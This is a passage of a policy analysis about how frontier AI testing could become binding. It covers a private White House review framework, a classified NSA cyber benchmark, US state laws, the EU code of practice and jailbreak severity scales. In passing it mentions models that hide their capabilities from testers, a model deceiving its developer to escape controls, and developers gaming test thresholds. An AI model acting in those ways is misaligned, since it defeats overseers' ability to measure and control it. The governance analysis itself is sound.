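The administration finished the framework in early August and presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies there agreed to it. The White House did not plan to publish the text, and no official version appears to have been released since. Outsiders know about it mostly from anonymous sources, whose account differs from the order in several ways.

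| | Executive order | August framework, as Nolan reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capability | Closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk |
| Open-weight models | No exemption | Apparently left out |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release, with the model as close to launch-ready as possible |
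| Who reviews the model | Not specified beyond the NSA director's determination | A mixture of officials from several parts of the administration |
| Security | Protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and against insiders | High-security environments, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |

A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". If so, a company that has read the framework may still be unable to tell whether it covers the company's next model. The company would have to ask officials, which gives them a good deal of discretion.

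Leaving out open-weight models seems hard to justify on safety grounds, because a test before release is most valuable when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. Nolan points out that the exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that most worry Washington. It probably matters less for those models, because Alibaba or DeepSeek would be unlikely to hand an unreleased model to American officials, and the NSA can download their models once they are out. The larger effect may be on American companies that release open-weight models. Avoiding a review could help them catch up, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

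The limits on employees' access could put developers that join at a disadvantage. Developers use their own unreleased models to write code and do research, and this can be dangerous, as OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face showed. Keeping staff away from a new model during the review would reduce that danger, but the company could lose up to a month of work with its best tool while a competitor that hadn't joined kept using its own.

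The secrecy drew criticism from both sides of the debate over regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, said that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears too much regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The evidence doesn't fully support Thierer's description, since nobody has shown that the government blocked a model for lack of a review under the framework. But after June, a company could reasonably worry about what would happen if it refused a review.

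### What six companies signed in September

On 29 September, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The list does not include any foreign developer, or Microsoft and Amazon, which helped draft Anthropic's jailbreak scale.

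The companies promised "robust internal controls" and an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board will evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the staff who oversee the controls are to have enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. AP noted that the companies were already doing some of this or had already promised to.

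Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also described it as a start. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration prefers for now to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, and that the vice president praised this approach on the day of the signing.

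Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that oversees the accord. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force had told developers to report incidents and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

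The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the six companies on 3 December. The White House published these dates that evening, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team inside the company to watch over model safety |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
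| End of December 2026 | Make public a dated roadmap for its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee that checks compliance |

The accord's wording gets weaker towards the end. The companies agreed to hire an auditor, but said only that they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

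The parts of the accord quoted in these reports don't specify an evaluation method, and they don't mention Anthropic's jailbreak scale or any test by CAISI or the NSA. The White House's statement on the deadlines doesn't specify a method either. The closest the quoted text comes to describing a test is a requirement that controls "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", so that models don't access technical systems in unexpected ways. This mainly concerns how a model behaves, which testers find hardest to measure.

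The deadlines create another problem because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have minimum standards. The auditor may at first have only a roadmap to check. The standards are also "internal", and the reported wording does not require the six companies to adopt the same ones. Each company's auditor could confirm that it had met its own standards, and the public would still not know which company had the best controls. The task force could prevent this by asking for common minimum standards before the January deadline.

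### Reasons to keep a test secret

The executive order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark, but one good reason is that secrecy helps keep the questions out of training data. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published question may end up in the training data along with its answer. SWE-bench Verified became much less useful partly for this reason. Even a developer that tried to exclude a public test from its training data might miss copies and discussions of it.

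Cyber tests can also contain dangerous information. The most realistic test of whether a model can discover new flaws gives it software with a flaw the public doesn't know about. Publishing that task would tell attackers where to look. The NSA may also want to compare a model with its own hackers, and publishing that comparison would reveal something about what they can do. The think tank IAPS, which welcomed the order, noted that advanced models are going into sensitive government systems and critical infrastructure. An adversary that knew exactly which attacks the government tested for would also learn which ones it had overlooked.

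If developers knew that a score of 60 led to designation, one of them might train or test a model so that it scored 59. Keeping the threshold secret makes this harder, though perhaps only for a while. Developers who can estimate their models' scores from their own tests can rule out part of the scale each time the government says whether a model is covered. On a 100-point scale, seven such decisions would locate the threshold to within a point if developers pooled their results and each new model fell in the middle of the remaining range. Real models would not be spaced so conveniently, but the threshold would still become easier to guess as designations accumulated.

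### What outsiders cannot check

Secrecy also makes faulty tests harder to find. OpenAI was able to find the ones in SWE-bench Verified because the tests were public. The NSA's testers may be excellent, but they could also write faulty tests, and a developer that saw only the result would have no way to find them.

Developers also need to know how precise a result is. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60 percent and a model can solve 55 percent of all the tasks the NSA might have chosen. On a test of 50 tasks chosen at random, the model has about a 29 percent chance of scoring 60 percent or more and becoming a covered model by luck. With 500 tasks, the chance is about 1 percent. A developer therefore needs to know the number of tasks to judge how much luck could have affected its result. The order says officials will share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which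 leaves officials to decide how much to explain.

Other governments also have difficulty examining the classified tests. Britain, Canada and Australia have close intelligence ties with the United States, so the NSA could in principle show them the tests. Other members of the international testing network, such as Japan and Kenya, would probably find it harder to get access. A government that can't examine a test is unlikely to accept the result in place of its own testing. Governments accept each other's chemical test results because they can read the test guidelines and inspect the laboratories. The order therefore does little to help AI developers avoid repeated testing in different countries.

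Auditors hired under the September accord without security clearances may not be able to see the results either. Knowing that the NSA had rated a model as very dangerous would help an auditor judge whether the company's controls were strong enough. The accord and the executive order both concern the safety of frontier models, but no published document connects them.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes the order as a shift from public-facing standards and transparency towards national security assessment. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill on frontier AI, objects to this shift. Nolan quotes her as arguing that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

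### One agency in two roles

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. It argues that this concentrates authority without outside validation, so nobody with the right expertise can catch errors.

Many regulators both write and apply rules, so combining the roles is less unusual than the objection suggests. But a drug company can usually read its regulator's criteria and challenge a decision in court. Here the criteria are classified, and the order says it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. The August framework may reduce the problem if several parts of the administration review each model, as Nolan reported, though the reviewers would all still belong to the same administration.

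The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres act as outside assessors. Examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, whose researchers had earlier criticised the formula behind CVSS. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who work on cybersecurity for the government. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation accepts that this would take more time and money but considers the increase manageable.

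This would be a clear improvement, because a second team could rerun a test and find a faulty answer key. The centres would be independent of developers but less independent of the government. Under the proposal, the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, would choose them. The NSA is part of that department, and an office there designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. Anthropic might reasonably doubt that an assessor chosen by the department would be neutral about its models.

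The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners that are based on what an organisation does. This seems easier to justify than publishing test questions, because a hospital or power company that knows why it failed to qualify can fix the problem, and an attacker would learn very little from the criteria. Published criteria might also have helped in June, when officials reportedly worried that Anthropic had shared Mythos with partners too closely linked to China.

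### A public procedure with secret questions

The government could publish how it tests models while keeping the tasks themselves secret. Schools do something similar with exams, where students know the syllabus, the time limit and the marking scheme but not the questions. For a cyber test, the published part could include:

- the types of attack tested, with a few sample tasks
- the number of tasks, attempts per task and computing power allowed
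- the tools the model gets, and whether its safeguards are on
- how graders score the answers and how often they make mistakes
- when testers replace old tasks

None of this would give a model the test answers. The list is close to what evaluators should already record under the international network's July guide, so American testers have helped write a public version of much of it.

Two further steps would make the secret part easier to trust. The NSA could publish a cryptographic hash of the tasks before it tests a model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It reveals practically nothing about the file's contents but changes if anyone alters them. When the agency retired and released the tasks, anyone could recalculate the code and confirm that these were the tasks it had used. This would show that nobody had changed the test to get a particular result, but not that the test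 was any good.

The agency could also disclose the scores of several older models already on sale. Developers could run their own tests on those models and compare the rankings. If the rankings matched, developers could estimate where a new model would rank on the government's tests. A large mismatch would be a reason to ask questions. Some results might be too sensitive to release, but a broad score range for each model would probably be enough.

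Some secrecy would remain, so some trust would still be needed. The government might also have good reasons to keep a few types of attack off the published list. But it has a much stronger case for hiding the tasks than for hiding the number of attempts or the definition of a covered model.

### Can a classified test become a de facto standard?

The framework has mixed results on the four questions for judging a method. Several leading developers have agreed to take part, which is a faster start than either jailbreak scale has had. But taking part doesn't mean they use the method themselves, because they can't run a classified test unless the NSA gives it to them, and they may be unable to publish the results. Outsiders can't tell how many models companies have submitted.

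No public evidence shows whether different testers would get the same result. The research centres could provide some if they ran the tests without first seeing the NSA's scores. Officials could then publish how often the results agreed without revealing any of the tasks.

The test's main strength is that people other than the developer can act on the result. A designation can affect when the government gets access to a model and which organisations receive it early, and a worrying result might lead officials to use their other powers. But customers, insurers and foreign regulators can't act on the results because they don't see them.

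Staying out carries no official penalty, though its actual consequences are uncertain. Joining may mean a delayed launch and a month of restricted internal use, which would give a company in a hurry good reason to decline if nothing else mattered. But the memory of June and the hope of looking approved to customers are reasons to accept. These pressures could make it normal for American developers to show each new model to the government before release, even if none of them adopts the government's test for its own use.

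The classified test therefore seems unlikely to become the industry standard in its present form. If the government published the procedure and the scores of some older models, developers and foreign institutes could build a close copy with their own questions. That unclassified copy would be much more likely than the original to become the standard.

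## How a voluntary method becomes binding

A developer could ignore a public copy of the government's cyber test, just as it can now ignore Anthropic's jailbreak scale. A method binds a company only when someone with power over it, such as a regulator, a large customer or a court, attaches a consequence to the method. The payment card industry did this for CVSS by writing a limit of 4.0 into its security rules. Several laws and contracts could do the same for AI tests, but most so far require a developer to have a method without specifying which one.

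### Naming a standard in a regulation

An agency can make a private standard binding by naming it in a regulation, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Anyone who breaks the standard then breaks the regulation. In the US, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of standards unique to the government, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) explains how agencies should apply the law when they regulate and when they buy.

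The circular expects five things of a body that writes consensus standards. Anthropic's scale does poorly on them:

| Requirement | What it means | Anthropic's July draft |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Interested parties can take part on equal terms | Anthropic invited comments and other developers, but began with partners it had chosen |
| Balance | No single interest dominates | The known drafters are all companies |
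| Due process | Published procedures, time to review drafts and a fair way to resolve objections | No known procedure |
| Appeals | Someone impartial hears complaints about procedure | No known procedure |
| Consensus | General agreement, though not necessarily unanimity | Unclear whether the partners endorse the text |

The Frontier Model Forum's rating would probably fail the balance requirement too, because the Forum represents only developers. An agency could still use either one. Where no suitable consensus standard exists, the circular lets agencies adopt a suitable one from another source, write their own, or ask a standards body to produce one.

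If a consensus body is likely to publish a suitable standard in time, however, the agency is supposed to take part in that work or follow it rather than write a competing standard. This gives developers a reason to start early. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning could discourage the agency from writing a federal standard even before the body had published anything, if its procedures were open enough to meet the five requirements.

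The circular says that mainly empirical methods of measurement or testing "will ordinarily warrant less scrutiny" than standards with less objective elements. A procedure for running a cyber benchmark might qualify for this lighter treatment, but a scale for judging whether an output "significantly accelerates" an expert probably would not. The circular also leaves agencies free to decide how much risk is acceptable, so an agency could adopt an industry's test and set its own threshold.

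Regulations change slowly, which is a serious problem for AI tests. A federal regulation incorporates a particular edition of a standard, and a new edition has no legal force until the agency amends the regulation. The circular tells agencies to review such references every three to five years, or sooner if the technology has changed. SWE-bench Verified lasted only 18 months, so an agency would do better to incorporate a procedure for replacing test questions than the questions themselves.

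The larger obstacle is that the circular gives agencies no new powers. An agency can incorporate a standard only into rules that a statute already allows it to make, and Congress has not required any agency to set safety tests for frontier models.

States can also give outside documents legal force by incorporating them by reference, including foreign ones. One bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have treated a developer as compliant if it had a suitable safety protocol and agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements of the EU's code of practice. Illinois enacted a different bill in 2026, which recognises only federal documents as substitutes for its own rules.

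### Promises that a state can enforce

California, New York and Illinois require "large frontier developers" to publish their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with them. All three laws apply this term to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

The California Legislature's SB 53 requires a developer to describe in its framework how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same words. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly more demanding, requiring developers to describe their approach "in detail".

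None of the three laws names a standard or defines when a practice has become industry consensus. A developer could probably comply by listing the standards it follows and saying why it rejected others. But if its framework says it will rate every jailbreak on Anthropic's voluntary scale, it is legally required to do so.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
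| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Who can seek the penalty | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |

New York originally allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes, but cut them to bring its law closer to California's. The reduced penalties are small for the companies concerned. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry it more than the penalty.

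These laws penalize developers for breaking promises but not for making weak ones, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to promise as little as possible. "We assess the severity of jailbreaks" carries much less legal risk than "we rate every jailbreak on a public scale and fix the serious ones within two weeks". A developer that regrets a promise can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

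Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that a federal law should let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. It preferred New York's RAISE Act as then written, which would have stopped companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York has since replaced that text with one much closer to SB 53, California's law. The state's new AI office can still make rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements. It might be able to require developers to publish the reasons for each jailbreak rating, but the act gives it no clear power to choose a test.

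Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws have together created a "de facto national compliance standard". This fairly describes the documents developers must publish, since the laws share most of their definitions and requirements. It would be misleading as a description of testing, because two developers can comply with all three laws using tests that have nothing in common.

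### How the laws define danger

The shared definition of catastrophic risk conflicts with Anthropic's scale. All three laws exclude information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, and foundation models include other companies' general-purpose models. Under Anthropic's scale, a developer may be able to rate a jailbreak CJS-0 because a rival's model gives the same help, but the laws don't exclude information on that ground.

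The laws cover fewer cyberattacks than the scale does. An attack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight and it causes either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. An attack in which a criminal directed a jailbroken model step by step would probably fall outside this definition, however serious the jailbreak. A model could therefore have a CJS-4 jailbreak that its developer's state-mandated framework did not need to mention.

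A developer also wouldn't normally have to report a jailbreak to a state. The laws require reports of "critical safety incidents", and most categories of these involve actual harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A researcher's demonstration that a prompt gets past a classifier doesn't fit any of these categories.

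### A way in for federal guidance

Federal guidance is normally not binding, but these state laws could make it so. Each state may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that a developer can follow in place of state requirements. A developer that chooses this option and then fails to comply with the federal document violates the state law.

In California and New York, the federal document can replace only the rules on reporting incidents. Illinois lets it replace the whole act, but only if it also requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's own. All three states require the document to cover incident reporting, so federal officials would have to combine a CAISI test method with rules on incidents and, for Illinois, on audits. The White House's September accord already includes auditors, and its task force has told developers to report incidents, so written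 guidance that built on the accord could meet these conditions.

The federal government may prefer to remove the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes an executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws deemed to impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and says New York's and California's could be prime targets. If a challenge succeeded before Congress passed a replacement, developers would no longer have most of the legal duties described here.

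### What an Illinois auditor will check

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its framework and assesses its internal controls. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

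The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The financial auditing profession wrote such standards over many decades, but auditors of frontier AI have very little that is comparable. A representative of the trade group TechNet told an Illinois committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Lawmakers clarified who could conduct an audit and what it should include, partly on Anthropic's recommendation, but TechNet still objected.

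TechNet's objection is sound, even though TechNet has an interest in weaker rules. An auditor can easily confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised, but needs something to compare those tests with to judge whether they were any good. Auditors who want protection from complaints about their judgement may welcome a published scale, so the audit requirement could spread a common method even though the act names none. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before audits become mandatory. Trial audits in 2027 would also show which questions auditors can't answer without a common method.

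### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act sets general duties, and European standards bodies write detailed "harmonised standards" that explain how to meet them. Once the European Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's official journal, regulators presume that a company following it has met the duties it covers. This is called presumption of conformity. A company can use another method, but it then has to show that the method meets those duties, so harmonised standards are often close to compulsory in practice even though they are legally voluntary.

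The act lets developers of general-purpose models rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. There was no such standard when the developers' duties began in August 2025. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Following the code is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but it is slightly weaker than a full presumption of conformity. The code's safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

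The chapter requires developers to assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. It says a good deal about how to test for them:

- Evaluations must be rigorous enough for others to reproduce the results.
- Testers must try at least as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as a realistic attacker would, and guard against a model that hides what it can do.
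- Safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks.
- Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.
- The developer must send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report on the model, normally by the time it goes on the market.

These requirements are much closer to a test method than anything in the American state laws. The European code requires every signatory to test for a model's full capability, while only seven of the twelve safety policies that METR compared in 2025 included such testing. But the code doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many attempts to allow or what score is too high, so two signatories could follow it carefully and still get results that can't be compared.

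Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the act and must persuade the AI Office that its own approach is adequate.

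The AI Office has stronger powers than any American body discussed here, leaving aside the federal government's power over exports. It can demand documents, gain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. The act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $10 billion in turnover could face a fine of $300 million, a hundred times the highest penalty for a single violation in New York or Illinois.

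Work on the harmonised standards has been slow. The Commission's first request, in 2023, covered high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the testing of general-purpose models. The two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their original 2025 deadline and released their first draft standard written for the act for public comment only in October of that year. A harmonised standard for testing frontier models is therefore probably years away. Until then, the AI Office's reaction to the first reports under the code may do more to define acceptable testing than any published text.

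### Government purchasing

A government can also require a test from companies that want to sell to it. The General Services Administration (GSA) does much of the federal government's buying and oversees more than $116 billion in contracts. In March 2026 it signed an agreement with CAISI (NIST, *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, 2026). CAISI will help the GSA evaluate models on USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try out and adopt AI systems. The two bodies will also produce guidelines for assessing a system before agencies use it, and tools for measuring how it performs afterwards.

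GSA said in its own announcement that other agencies would be able to use the resulting guidelines and checklists. Neither announcement mentions a minimum score or says the government will refuse to buy a model that does badly. The tests under the agreement also have a different purpose from safety tests. GSA wants to help agencies adopt AI faster and with more confidence, so it will test performance, security and functionality in ordinary government work. A model could do well on these tests and still help an attacker break into a power company.

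Contract terms would have more force than a checklist. In early 2026 the GSA proposed a clause, "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems". According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, it would apply both to contractors that supply AI to the government and to those that only use AI while doing other work. Contractors in the second group would probably demand assurances from the developers of the models they use, so the clause could affect developers that sell nothing to the government. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) reported that the agency postponed the clause in March to allow more time for comments.

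If a clause like this named a test, a contractor that skipped the test would breach the contract. A contractor that knowingly lied about the result to get paid could also face triple damages under the False Claims Act. But a developer can always give up the sale. Anthropic kept its restrictions on military use in March even though the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, so the threat of losing government business doesn't always change a developer's behaviour.

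### Negligence and industry custom

Courts can give a voluntary method legal weight without a new law. Someone harmed by a jailbroken model could sue its developer for negligence, and would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. American courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of what reasonable care requires. If most developers rated jailbreaks and fixed the critical ones within days, the plaintiff could use that practice as evidence against a developer that did neither.

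Following the custom is not a complete defence. In March 1928, two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off the Atlantic coast. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed forecasts that would have led a prudent captain to seek shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 a federal appeals court still held these tugs' owners liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

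A developer that used the same scale as all its competitors could still lose in court if the whole industry had neglected a cheap and obvious precaution. A developer with an unusual method could win by showing that its method was at least as good as the common one. A shared method would help both sides by giving the court a starting point.

Hand later expressed reasonable care as a formula, in a 1947 case about another barge. A party is negligent for not taking a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the loss (L). Suppose a stricter classifier would cost a developer $5 million in lost sales, and the attack it would prevent would cause $2 billion in damage. If the chance of that attack is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $2 million and the formula doesn't require the classifier. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $20 million and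 the formula requires it.

Much of the argument would be about probability, which a severity rating doesn't provide. Anthropic's scale accounts for how easily people can find and use a jailbreak, but it doesn't estimate how likely an attack is. Courts also don't apply the formula mechanically. Still, a high rating in the developer's own files would help the person suing, because it would show that the developer knew about the danger.

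New York and Illinois don't let private citizens sue over violations of their AI acts, but both preserve duties and remedies under other law, so these lawsuits remain available. Under New York's act, a developer may also argue that someone else was responsible. A developer would blame the criminal who used the jailbreak, and a court might agree. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and a catastrophic loss could exceed everything the developer owns.

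Insurers can act earlier, by refusing to cover a developer that hasn't tested its safeguards or by charging less to one that gets good results. Cyber insurers already ask customers about precautions such as multi-factor authentication. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. But insurers need to estimate how often losses occur, and there is no long record of attacks that used jailbroken frontier models. The largest developers may also be rich enough to do without insurance for ordinary losses, and no insurer could cover the worst ones.

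### A penalty without a published threshold

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic before any agreed scale existed. Export law lets the department impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company, and it exempts most such decisions from the usual public comment requirements and from ordinary court review. An order can therefore take effect within hours, which would be useful in a real emergency.

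Developers still have to guess which jailbreaks would lead to such an order. Officials could reduce this uncertainty by saying, for example, that they would not consider controls for a jailbreak below a certain level on a named scale. They could keep an exception for emergencies. Such a statement would give every American developer a strong reason to use that scale without requiring them to.

### One rating followed through each route

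Suppose that in February 2028 a researcher confidentially reports a jailbreak to a large American developer. The developer scores it 3 for capability gain, 3 for breadth, 2 for ease of weaponization and 1 for discoverability. The total of 9 is just enough for "High" if each level covers four points, as in the earlier illustration. The developer has promised in its published framework to fix any High jailbreak within 14 days, but the repair takes 30. Nobody is hurt. The developer has also signed the European code and sells its model to federal agencies.

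| Route | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Federal regulation | Nothing, unless a regulation names the scale |
| State laws | Fix the jailbreak within 14 days, because its framework says so, or risk a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation in each state |
| Illinois audit | Give the auditor the records; if the auditor considers the delay a material deviation, the report must describe it |
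| European code | Reconsider whether the model's risks are still acceptable, and update its report to the AI Office if the jailbreak seriously undermines its earlier reasoning |
| Federal purchasing | Nothing, unless a contract says otherwise |
| Negligence | Nothing yet, because there is no harm to sue over |
| Insurance | Whatever its policy requires, possibly including notice to the insurer |
| Export controls | Nothing, unless the Commerce Department sends an order |

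The rating triggers a fixed deadline in only one of these routes, because the developer chose to promise one. If the developer's framework had said only that it "assesses the severity of jailbreaks", the same 30-day repair would not have broken a promise. The European duty would be the same, because it depends on how the jailbreak affects the model's safeguards, not on the jailbreak's CJS level.

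Now suppose an attacker discovers the jailbreak on day 20 and uses it to shut down several hospitals, causing $1.2 billion in damage. If the model carried out the attack without meaningful human oversight, this is a critical safety incident, and the developer must report it within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California. If the attacker closely supervised the model, the developer may not have to report the attack to any of the three states. In either case the hospitals could sue, and they would point out that the developer had rated the jailbreak High and was already six days past its own deadline when the attack began.

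The developer could have avoided most of this trouble by scoring the jailbreak one point lower on any axis. The total would then have been 8 and the level Medium, and the 14-day deadline would not have applied. State law forbids misleading statements about compliance with a framework, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a one-point difference on such a subjective scale would be easy to defend. When ratings have legal consequences, a developer that rates its own jailbreaks partly decides its own legal duties.

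## Who should write and maintain the method

The choice of who maintains the scale matters at least as much as the wording of its levels. A developer that lowers its own score by a point may escape one deadline, but the maintainer could quickly cut many companies' ratings to zero by adding jailbroken rival models to the list of tools attackers already have.

### The candidates

Six kinds of body could do the work. The entries in the table are rough judgements based on how each has behaved so far.

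| Body | Knowledge | Independence from developers | Speed | Openness | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Very high | Low | Months | Low | Members can agree to follow it |
| CAISI, UK AISI | High | High, but access is voluntary | Months | Medium | Mostly advisory |
| NSA | Very high on cyberattacks | High | Months | Very low | Sets the federal threshold |
| Independent evaluators | High | Disputed | Weeks to months | Medium | None |
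| International network of institutes | High | High | Months | Medium | None, but members can adopt its guides |
| ISO/IEC | Depends on who takes part | Medium | Years | High, through national bodies | Strong in trade and purchasing |

The best-informed candidates tend to be the least independent. Developers see the attacks on their own products and know how their classifiers work, so their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, could probably write the most realistic scale. But it would also be deciding how lenient to be with its own members. The Forum warned in 2025 that judging each model only by the danger it adds to the existing market can lead to "risk creep", in which each release seems to add little risk but the total keeps rising.

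CAISI and UK AISI come closest to combining knowledge with independence, because they have tested models from several competing developers and sell none themselves. UK AISI has also written that the science is too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. That view counts in its favour, because a maintainer who held it would be slow to turn a severity scale into a pass mark. CAISI's weakness is its closeness to the White House. If one administration could rewrite the scale in private, foreign governments and any developer that had quarrelled with that administration would have little reason to trust it.

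The NSA knows more about real attacks than the others, but it works in secret and already sets and applies a federal threshold. Evaluators can move quickly, but their access depends on developers' goodwill (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Keeping a store of unfixed jailbreaks would also make them attractive targets. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

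### Three years for a standard, months for a model

ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. National bodies comment on drafts and vote on the result, and ISO reviews each standard at least every five years. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had reached version 5.2 by November, which is two updates in about five months. At that rate, it would release about fourteen more versions while ISO finished one standard. Many would be small updates, but attackers' tools would also change a great deal in that time.

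The Linux Foundation, which hosts open software projects, took a faster route when it wrote a format for listing a program's components and then had ISO and IEC adopt the finished text in 2021. It now hosts the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will write open specifications that turn international standards into criteria an assessor can check. Appia could perhaps take the same route with these specifications.

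A slow standards process does less damage if it covers only the parts of the method that change slowly. ISO could reasonably standardise what testers record and how they handle conflicts of interest. The list of tools available to attackers changes quickly, so it needs a maintainer that can update it within weeks.

### A private board with public backing

In the 1930s Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, the power to set accounting rules. Since 1973 the SEC has relied on a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), to write them. The board's seven members work full time and must cut ties with their former employers. They publish drafts for comment, and the SEC can overrule them.

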